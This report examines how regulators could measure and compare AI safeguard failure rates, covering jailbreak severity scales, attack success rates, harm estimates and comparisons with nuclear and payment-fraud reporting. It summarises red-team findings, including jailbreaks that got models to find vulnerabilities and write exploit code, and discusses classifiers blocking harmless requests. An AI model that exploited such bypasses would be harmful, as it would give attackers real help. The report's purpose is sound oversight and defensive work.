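Anthropic says the technique the new classifier blocks gave attackers nothing new. It also acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. If users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day and the false-positive rate rose by 0.1 percentage points, the classifier would block 10,000 more of them daily.

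### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes:

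| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
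| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Capability gain is about hacking skill, and ease of weaponization is about skill at using AI models. A jailbreak can therefore be trivial to use but useless to a professional hacker. Capability gain also falls if the model produces many exploits that don't work, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the ones that do.

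The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, but if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique would be CJS-0, although it led to the shutdown of two models. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials is CJS-0.

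Scorers can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but never to lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others. The rule prevents a firm from lowering a bad score at the last step, but if the firm also scores the four axes, it can be lenient there instead. A regulator could spot such leniency more easily by collecting the axis scores along with the final level.

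Because the scale adds the scores for each axis, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. A jailbreak that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability gets the same total as one with those two scores reversed, if their other scores match. The first gives attackers more capability and the second is easier to obtain, so a regulator may not consider them equally serious. Confidentiality also lowers the discoverability score, so a non-disclosure agreement can make a jailbreak look less severe even if someone else could soon find it.

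### One behaviour, different scores

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In two hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. In a third, a present-day model finds it, but every scanner already detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in all three examples, and only the available tools differ.

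This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can distort a trend. Suppose testers find ten jailbreaks in a firm's model every quarter, and all unlock the same hacking skill. If another company releases an open-weight model with that skill, the ten jailbreaks fall to CJS-0 even though the firm's safeguards haven't changed. Total risk to the public may have risen, because attackers can now get the skill without a jailbreak.

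Economists separate inflation from real growth by valuing different years' output at the same prices. Scorers could similarly rate each jailbreak twice, once against current tools and once against a list of tools fixed at the start of the year. The regulator could use the first rating to help decide how to respond to the jailbreak and the second to compare quarters.

Someone still has to choose the list. GPT-5.5, for example, has its own safeguards, so testing it with them switched off would exaggerate what the public can already get from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called its "baselining challenge" an open question that might benefit from common industry practices.

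### The Frontier Model Forum's rating and its rivals

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so leading developers seem to be converging on what makes a jailbreak serious. The Forum's backing could also bring in OpenAI, which Anthropic did not name among the partners for its draft.

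A shared scale would solve only part of the problem if the companies also control it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the firms it rates would lack credibility, and prefers an independent standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project and so has an interest in recommending OWASP, but companies that control their own ratings have a conflict of interest whichever group might replace them.

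CNAS would give the job to government and use different axes. Three of them roughly correspond to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but took days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, which could matter a great deal to someone planning a cyberattack with many steps.

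Resilient Cyber also points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model with control of a company's servers. The objection is strong when an outsider hijacks someone else's AI system. It matters less for misuse, because the attacker usually has an ordinary account and chooses which tools to connect.

### Whether scorers agree

The June dispute suggests that scorers could disagree widely, though the two sides had neither a common scale nor, at first, the same evidence. Anthropic published its draft without a test of whether independent scorers reach the same level. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Several people could score the same 50 jailbreak reports separately, and a statistician could then calculate Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two scorers:

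kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two scorers agree on 35 of the 50 reports, or 70%. If each rates 60% of reports CJS-0, 20% CJS-1, 10% CJS-2 and 5% at each of the top two levels, they would agree on 41.5% by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.415) ÷ 0.585, or about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A regulator would also want to know how far apart the scorers were when they disagreed, since a two-level difference could mean one thought the jailbreak ten or twenty times as serious as the other.

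Firms also have a reason to give findings low severity scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers like to boast of surviving outside testing, and that a finding in one firm's top category might barely interest another. If developers grade findings themselves, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A firm could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and its published statistics would include those decisions. This would be a useful check, though researchers who have already received their reward may not appeal a score that is too low.

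The method used to set severity levels in CVSS could also help check the levels in a jailbreak scale. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the CVSS developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups. They then used experts' comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe and set the boundaries between levels. Jailbreak experts could compare a smaller set of combinations. If they consistently ranked one jailbreak above another with the same total, that would show that simply adding the ratings is the wrong way to measure severity.

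Even a well-built severity score doesn't show how likely an attack is. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a method that also accounts for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. A regulator could at least require firms to report a jailbreak's severity level together with any evidence of real use.

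### Adding levels together

A regulator might want to combine a quarter's jailbreaks into one severity-weighted number. Anthropic says each level is several times more serious than the last, but it doesn't give the multiple, and which firm looks worse can depend on the multiple the regulator picks. Suppose testers put the same effort into two firms and find one CJS-4 jailbreak at firm A, and 30 CJS-1 and 10 CJS-2 jailbreaks at firm B. Each CJS-1 jailbreak counts as 1 point in the weighted totals below.

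| Method | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jailbreaks | 1 | 40 |
| Sum of the level numbers | 4 | 50 |
| Each level worth 3 times the last | 27 | 60 |
| Each level worth 5 times the last | 125 | 80 |
| Each level worth 10 times the last | 1,000 | 130 |

Firm B looks worse if each severity level counts up to about four times as much as the one below it, and firm A looks worse if the multiple is larger. Adding the level numbers is the least defensible method, because it treats a critical jailbreak as only four times as serious as a low one. An average would be even easier to manipulate, since a firm could lower it by recording more trivial jailbreaks.

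A safer report would give the number of jailbreaks at each level, much as road-safety figures separate deaths from serious and slight injuries. It would also give the hours testers spent looking for them. Critical jailbreaks may be too rare to show a quarterly trend. If a firm averaged one CJS-4 jailbreak a year and they occurred at random, it would have none in about 78% of quarters, so a quarter without one would be weak evidence that its safeguards had improved.

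## Why the same rate means different things at different firms

Suppose two firms grade jailbreaks on the same severity scale, and both report an attack success rate of 1% per attempt. The first firm bans an account after three harmful requests, and the second after 300. If attempts are independent and banned users cannot return, an attacker has about a 3% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first firm and about a 95% chance from the second. A regulator who saw only the two rates would think the firms were equally safe.

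### How many tries an attacker gets

In practice, banned users often return. The table shows how much that matters if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success.

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Ban after 3 attempts, one account | 3 | 3% |
| Ban after 3 attempts, 20 accounts | 60 | 45% |
| Ban after 3 attempts, 100 accounts | 300 | 95% |
| Ban after 300 attempts, one account | 300 | 95% |

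The difference between the two firms disappears if an attacker has 100 accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes people using "thousands of fake accounts" to copy the abilities of advanced models. Anthropic has also seen misuse through login details stolen from business customers, in which case the banned account belongs to the victim. To interpret the 1% rate, a regulator would need to know how fast a firm bans accounts and how hard it is to get a new one.

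Once a model has been downloaded, nobody can ban its user, and the developer can't limit attempts, add a classifier to that copy, or fix a weakness in it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but it complied almost every time when they used any one of three simple jailbreaks. One was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model. It still worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes to apply.

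DeepSeek could truthfully have reported a failure rate of 0% from the direct requests. The team ran its tests through DeepSeek's own online service. The company could still add protections there, but it couldn't add them for anyone who had already downloaded the model. A 1% failure rate for a hosted model can fall next week if the developer retrains a classifier, while the same rate for a downloaded model is more likely to rise as people share jailbreaks.

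### What the firm forbids

Two firms with different rules can report the same failure rate even if one answers more harmful requests. Suppose a test contains 200 clearly harmful requests and 800 borderline ones. Firm A forbids only the clearly harmful requests and answers 6 of them. Firm B forbids all 1,000 and answers 2 clearly harmful requests and 28 borderline ones. Each firm answered 3% of the requests it forbids, but Firm A answered three times as many clearly harmful ones.

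A wide margin also makes a typical failure less harmful. If an attacker finds a way to make requests look slightly safer than they are, the first to get through will probably be those closest to the boundary. These requests are mostly harmless if the firm has a wide margin, but harmful if it has none. Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards much larger than for any of its earlier models, so a simple count of failures would have made the company look especially bad.

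The rules can also change between reports. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it began to let the public version find software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them. Partly for that reason, users of its coding tool could expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, which was a safeguard failure. Much the same behaviour from Fable 5.1 would be permitted, although the exploit code the researchers obtained in one case would still count as a failure. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes a similar rule for Astra, which the public can use for secure code review but not to create exploits.

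What Anthropic treats as high-risk can change when competitors release new models. For Fable 5, Anthropic treated vulnerability finding as high-risk only if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same flaws. As with severity scores, a competitor's new model can therefore lower the failure count without any change to Fable 5. To compare firms, a regulator would have to choose a set of requests that all of them forbid and count failures on those separately.

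### Which products and users the rate covers

Firms now offer the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly reserved Astra's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in areas of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses.

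Suppose a firm's public version answers 1% of a test's harmful requests and its version for vetted users answers 40%. If 5% of the test's requests go to the vetted users' version, the combined rate is about 3%, but if the firm leaves that version out, the rate is 1%. Leaving it out makes sense when the answers go to vetted scientists, as the firm intends, but not when they go to someone who stole a scientist's password. Reporting a separate rate for each access tier would avoid having to choose which versions to count.

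The failure rate can vary even between settings of one product. Conley and Chang, researchers at the technology company Cisco, tested a version of Grok 4.1 Fast and found that attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded 43% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 88% with it off. A firm that sells both settings could report whichever rate it preferred.

The number of harmful answers also depends on who uses the product. If two firms each fail on 1% of harmful requests, the one that receives 50,000 such requests a quarter gives 500 harmful answers, and the one that receives 500 gives 5. A service sold only to hospitals will probably attract fewer would-be attackers than a free public chatbot.

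Attackers can also move between firms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others, so safety depends heavily on the least protected capable models available. Suppose two firms each have 500 attackers, and the first improves its safeguards so much that 400 of its attackers move to the second. The second firm would then give 80% more harmful answers with no change in its failure rate.

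### How much a harmful answer helps

A failure matters more if the model knows more. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how often it complies with dangerous requests once the safeguards are on. They illustrated this with four models that are now superseded:

| Model | Score on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge | Dangerous requests answered |
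|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The last three models would look similar in a report of compliance rates, but o1's answers were more likely to be correct. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used test questions too harmless to trigger the safeguards. The resulting scores measure knowledge, which isn't the same as uplift.

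A firm may not need safeguards at all if its model can't do serious harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes two kinds, one based on the model's inability to do serious harm and the other on safeguards that control an ability it does have. A safeguard failure rate of 50% might be acceptable for a firm relying on the first kind but alarming for a firm relying on the second.

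Earlier tests found that jailbroken models lose some of their ability, but the most capable models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. They used multiple-choice science questions in place of harmful requests because the questions have known answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 scored higher on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

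Jailbreaking can widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one. For example, a strong model that scores 80% would still score about 74% after losing 7.7% of its score to jailbreaking, while a weak model that scores 50% would fall to about 33% after losing 33.1%. The gap would grow from 30 points to about 40, so two firms with the same failure rate could be giving attackers very different amounts of help.

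The average loss of performance from jailbreaks also matters less than the loss from the best one, because attackers can choose which jailbreak to use. The strongest that Zhu and colleagues tested got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. The loss may be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. That may give some protection against complex cyberattacks, but Zhu and colleagues, like Gleave, advise developers not to rely on such losses.

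### When two rates can be compared

Even if two firms had the same rules, products and users, their tests might measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to.

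Checking the first condition requires each firm to state what counts as success, which attacker goals the test represents, and what the attacker may do, including the number of tries. The two firms with different ban rules fail this check if the regulator wants to know an attacker's chance of success, because their rates measure single attempts and that chance also depends on how many attempts each firm allows. They pass if the regulator only wants to know how reliably each system blocks one request.

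The second condition can fail because of the requests used in the test. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. The reported success rates without any jailbreak ranged from 31% to 52%. They found that many of the prompts were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy if answered. A model that sensibly answered the harmless questions would have a higher failure rate than one that refused them.

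Using the same judge for both firms doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In one of the team's examples, two systems both fail on half of all attempts, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each system's responses, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge misses 24% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but misses 10% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses. The team recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and correcting the rates when the errors differ much.

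Some disagreements between tests reflect real differences in how models behave. In May 2026, Conley and Chang published results for 15 proprietary models under two kinds of attack. In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends one message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker adapts over a conversation. Four of the models show how much the order changed:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
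|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite had the highest single-turn rate of these four models and the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15. The researchers held only about 97 conversations with each model, but even if each conversation counted as one result, chance would be unlikely to explain the multi-turn gap between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite.

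The two tests used different sets of prompts, which may explain part of the reversal. They also covered subjects such as profanity and hate speech, and left out the filters used in finished products, so they don't show which of these firms best prevented help with weapons. But they are good evidence that a regulator's choice of a single form of attack may largely determine which firm ranks first. Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which was the case for eight of the 15 models.

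### From a failure rate to an estimate of risk

One way to deal with all these differences is to convert each firm's results into an estimate of harm. Clymer and colleagues describe how a developer could do this for novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. In simplified form, their calculation is:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the safeguarded model − chance of success without it)

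An "attempt" here is a person's whole project to cause large-scale harm, lasting more than two weeks, not one try at a jailbreak. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people would persist and how likely they would be to succeed without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous abilities help the experts estimate the chance of success if the model had no safeguards, and how many requests a novice would make per day. Red-teamers then measure how much time the safeguards add.

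Suppose 20 novices start such a project each year. Fourteen would give up after two months, and six would continue for six months. Each needs answers to three requests a day. Getting past the safeguards takes one extra day for every day of work, so two months of effort achieve what one month would without safeguards. The percentages below are invented.

| Situation | Chance of success after 2 months | Chance of success after 6 months | Expected successes per year |
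|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Model with safeguards | 0.5% | 3% | 0.25 |

The safeguarded model adds about 0.18 expected successes a year, compared with 0.81 for the model without safeguards, so the safeguards remove about 78% of the added risk. If each success caused $1 billion of damage, the safeguarded model would still add about $180 million in expected damage a year.

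The failure rate affects this calculation by determining the extra time an attacker needs. At 1% per attempt, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average for each answer. At two minutes per attempt, three answers take ten hours, or roughly the extra day in the example. But a 1% rate can also come from a tester who fails 990 times, finds a universal jailbreak and then gets ten answers in a row. An attacker who did the same would spend 33 hours searching and almost no time afterwards, so the safeguards would barely reduce the risk. An average rate hides this difference, but the curves that Clymer and colleagues plot for each red-teamer would show it.

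The method also allows for bans. Red-teamers in the main group keep their accounts but learn when they would have lost them, and for each ban the developer adds the time it takes to get a new account to their totals. A separate group measures that time. Suppose it is a day, and an attacker needs an average of 100 attempts per answer. At the firm that bans after three attempts, the attacker would lose about 33 accounts and more than a month for each answer. At the firm that allows 300, the average answer would take a little over three hours of trying, plus a third of a day lost to bans.

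Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they believe a developer can make all of them conservative. The weakest assumption is probably that a fixed number of projects begins each year. Nobody can observe that number directly, and publicity about a jailbreak could raise it. If the true number were 200 instead of 20, the estimated risk would be ten times as high with the same safeguards.

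They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how much time a project takes, but a helpful model might persuade someone to start, and someone else might stop for fear of being reported to the police. They further assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. A real attacker whose requests were blocked might look for a way to do without them or send them to another firm's model.

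The method works best for slow projects that need many answers. In one simulation, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, which left time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. A cyberattack that needed only a few answers could be over in days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a regulator would be unwise to treat its output as a forecast of deaths or damage. It could still be useful for comparing firms. If the regulator gave every firm the same figures for the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they cause, errors in the number of attackers and the damage would largely cancel out when it compared firms' results. They would not cancel out if attackers strongly preferred one firm's model.

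### How reporting changes behaviour

Once a regulator judges firms by their failure rates, the firms have a reason to lower those rates, and the easiest way may be to forbid less. If firm B in the earlier example stopped forbidding the 800 borderline requests, its failure rate would fall from 3% to 1%, although its model would give the same harmful answers as before. The change might also be good policy, as Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability finding may well have been, so a regulator shouldn't assume bad faith. As with a change of test, it could ask for the rate under both the old and the new rules for one reporting period.

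A firm could also report a lower rate by using an easier test. It could use direct requests, which DeepSeek's model always refused, or leave out multi-turn attacks if its model handles them badly. It could also fix only the weaknesses that count most in the total. In Cisco's single-turn test, one type of attack succeeded 37.5% of the time across the 15 models, and Conley and Chang note that fixing that type alone could noticeably lower the total. This would make the model safer, but if attackers could easily switch to another type, the improvement would be smaller than the new total implied.

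A firm can also lower its miss rate by blocking more requests. The table compares three hypothetical safeguards at a firm that receives 10 million harmless biology requests a quarter.

| Safeguard | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient classifier | 5% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Same classifier, stricter setting | 1% | 2% | 200,000 |
| Better classifier | 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

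A regulator that saw only the miss rates would give the second and third safeguards equal credit. If it also had the false-positive rates, it could see that the second firm achieved its lower miss rate by blocking 190,000 extra requests. Those extra blocks may be justified if the alternative is help with a biological weapon. Anthropic defended its near-total block on biology at Fable 5's launch on those grounds, and added that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

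The false-positive rate needs a suitable denominator too. If biology makes up 1% of a firm's harmless traffic and the firm blocks all of it and nothing else, the false-positive rate is 1% across all traffic but 100% for biology. A better measure would be the share of legitimate requests blocked within each sensitive field, using a fixed list that working scientists and security staff helped write.

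### A common test or each firm's own

An outside body could remove many of these differences by running one test on every firm. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes this case, pointing out that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared a new model with their previous one. Such comparisons can show that a model has improved without showing whether it is secure. FAR.AI found large differences between developers that no reader could have worked out from their separate reports. An outside tester also has less reason to choose an easy test. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic itself describes independent evaluation of safeguards as increasingly important.

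The case for firm-specific measures is that a common test has to leave out much of what makes firms different. It can include only requests that every firm forbids, so it doesn't measure whether a firm enforces its other rules. It may also miss the protection that account bans and identity checks provide, especially if firms give testers accounts exempt from bans. A developer that knows its own classifiers can target their weak points and repeat the tests whenever it changes the classifiers. An outside body with a fixed set of attacks can't easily do either. The form of attack can also reverse how firms rank, so the body's choice of attacks could favour one safeguard design over another.

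These objections apply most strongly to using a common test alone. Firm-specific measures are better for finding weaknesses and tracking one firm's progress, but regulators can't use them to rank firms, because each firm would be measuring something different. A regulator that wants to compare firms needs a common test, preferably with a core of clearly harmful requests, both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, and separate results for each access tier.

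## Existing reporting rules and what a safeguard return could contain

Regulators in other industries already act on failure rates that firms calculate themselves. US nuclear plants submit quarterly reports of sudden reactor shutdowns, and European payment companies track the share of the money they move that goes to fraudsters. AI rules in the EU, California and New York require developers to report serious incidents and assess risks, but none prescribes a safeguard failure rate.

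### Reactor shutdowns

A reactor sometimes has to shut down suddenly because equipment fails or an operator makes a mistake. These shutdowns rarely harm anyone, but each one relies on the plant's safety systems, so frequent shutdowns make an accident more likely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore uses this indicator:

indicator = unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation in the last four quarters

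NEI (2013), the nuclear industry's trade body, explains in its reporting guideline that 7,000 hours is about a year of operation for a reactor that runs 80% of the time. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* lists the thresholds:

| Colour | Indicator | NRC's name for the band |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 3.0 or less | None |
| White | Above 3.0 | Increased regulatory response |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | Required regulatory response |
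| Red | Above 25.0 | Unacceptable performance |

The guideline gives figures for an example plant:

| Quarter | Shutdowns in last four quarters | Hours in last four quarters | Indicator | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 1998 | 2 | 7,456 | 1.9 | Green |
| Q3 1998 | 3 | 8,592 | 2.4 | Green |
| Q4 1998 | 5 | 8,568 | 4.1 | White |
| Q1 1999 | 6 | 8,183 | 5.1 | White |

The last value is 6 × 7,000 ÷ 8,183. With the same hours, the plant would have turned yellow at 8 shutdowns and red at 30.

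Six events are too few for a precise rate. If shutdowns happen at random, the 95% confidence interval around 5.1 runs from about 1.9 to 11.2, which covers green, white and yellow. The NRC still acts on the 5.1, which is sensible because the thresholds mainly show where inspectors may need to spend more time, and an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than a missed problem.

Much of the guideline deals with borderline cases. Plants leave out shutdowns that are part of a planned test or that operators start to protect the plant from an approaching tornado. They must count an unintended shutdown during a risky procedure, even if everyone knew it might happen. If a plant and its NRC inspector disagree about how to apply the guideline, they can refer the question to a joint group of industry and NRC staff, whose published answers become part of the guideline.

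A plant that ran for fewer than 2,400 hours in the past four quarters reports its raw numbers but gets no indicator value, because so few hours can make the rate misleadingly high. The rule also prevents a single shutdown from turning a plant white, since one shutdown in exactly 2,400 hours gives a value of 2.9.

Plants file their data by the 21st day after the quarter ends. If they later find an error that moves an indicator across a threshold, they have to send a correction as soon as practical, but smaller errors can wait for the next return. According to NRC's *Performance Indicators*, inspectors regularly verify the data, and NRC combines it with its own inspection results.

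Critics complain that nearly all plants score green, so the colours do little to show which ones are safer. This is partly because of how NRC set the thresholds. According to *Reactor Oversight Process*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, NRC drew the line between green and white where 95% of reactors were already doing better. It based the higher thresholds largely on risk. If the whole industry improves, even fewer plants cross from green to white.

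A worse-than-average plant can also stay green by chance. Suppose a typical plant averages one unplanned shutdown per 7,000 hours and a worse one averages two. In a year of 7,000 hours, the typical plant has a 2% chance of turning white and the worse plant 14%, so the worse plant would be green about six years in seven. Although a white result is a good reason to inspect, a green one is therefore weak evidence that a plant is as safe as others.

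### Payment fraud

For online payments, EU rules normally require a customer to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment company skip this check for payments that it assesses as low-risk, as long as its fraud rate is low enough:

fraud rate = value of unauthorised and fraudulent online payments ÷ value of all online payments of the same type

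The company calculates the rate every quarter over the previous 90 days. Stolen money counts even if the company recovers it, and the denominator includes payments that went through the full check. The limit is stricter for larger payments:

| Size of payment for which the company may skip the check | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
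| Up to €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Up to €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Suppose a company handles €200 million in online card payments over 90 days, of which €150,000 is fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.075%, so it may skip the check for low-risk card payments up to €100. It would have to cut fraud to €120,000 to skip the check for payments up to €250.

A company that exceeds a limit must tell its supervisor immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must return to full checks for payments of that size until it has a quarter at or below the limit. Auditors also review the method and the reported rates at least once a year. The rules give companies a commercial reason to reduce fraud, because customers are more likely to complete a payment with fewer steps.

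### What makes these events countable

A reactor shutdown is hard to miss, since the control room records it and the plant stops supplying power. Payment fraud is easier to hide, but victims usually notice that money is missing and complain to their bank. A person who gets a model to help with a weapon has no reason to tell anyone, and the developer may never find out.

Payment companies can measure how much fraudsters steal even though fraudsters constantly change their methods, so attackers alone don't make a useful rate impossible. The harder problem with jailbreaks is that nobody complains when one succeeds.

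The reactor and payment rates also use suitable denominators, because a reactor could shut down during any hour of operation and a criminal could steal any euro a company moves. Hardly any requests to an AI model come from people seeking weapons, so dividing failures by all requests mostly measures how popular the model is. The payment fraud rate has a milder version of this weakness, since it falls when a company gains many honest customers, but enough fraud occurs for a supervisor to see real changes.

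Both industries also agree on what counts as an event. Nuclear plants and inspectors share a guideline with detailed examples, while AI companies are still drafting scales for how serious a jailbreak is. The nuclear guideline suggests that a short definition won't be enough. Even for something as concrete as a sudden change in a reactor's power, NEI's guideline takes several pages to cover storms, jellyfish in the cooling water and faulty instruments.

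Another nuclear indicator, which covers emergency response, is a closer model for AI safeguards. Real radiation emergencies are too rare to measure how well staff respond to them, so plants hold drills. The NRC's indicator is the percentage of required actions that staff performed promptly and accurately in drills and real events over eight quarters. A plant is rated white below 90% and yellow below 70%. Test requests that an auditor inserts into live traffic would work in much the same way. However, reactor staff usually know when they are in a drill, whereas an AI developer's staff and systems should not be able to recognise a test request.

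### What AI rules require now

Current AI rules require two kinds of report. An incident report describes one event soon after the developer learns of it, while a periodic report describes a model or its risks on a schedule or at each release.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to defeat them, including jailbreaks. Developers must describe their risk assessment and safeguards in a model report and give it to the EU's AI Office by the time they release the model.

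*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how a developer might put the Code into practice. The hypothetical developer repeats its full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the repeat if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer compared with an earlier one, or if nothing relevant about the model has changed since the last report.

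The last exception would be a poor fit for a safeguard failure rate, because that rate can rise as new jailbreaks spread even if the model stays the same. A regulator who wanted to track safeguards would need new tests every quarter.

The Code also requires incident reports, with deadlines ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports cover actual harm and serious security breaches, so a jailbreak that testers discover and nobody uses would not normally have to be reported.

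California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also separates single incidents from periodic reports. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer in ways that substantially increase catastrophic risk. A jailbreak is not by itself a critical safety incident, even if it gets the model to give weapons advice.

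Under SB 53, large developers also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries do not cover what members of the public manage to get from the models.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring developers to report jailbreaks. It counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak could arguably have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition of amendments that largely replaced its text with California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

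| Rule | Incident reports | Periodic reports | Safeguard failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
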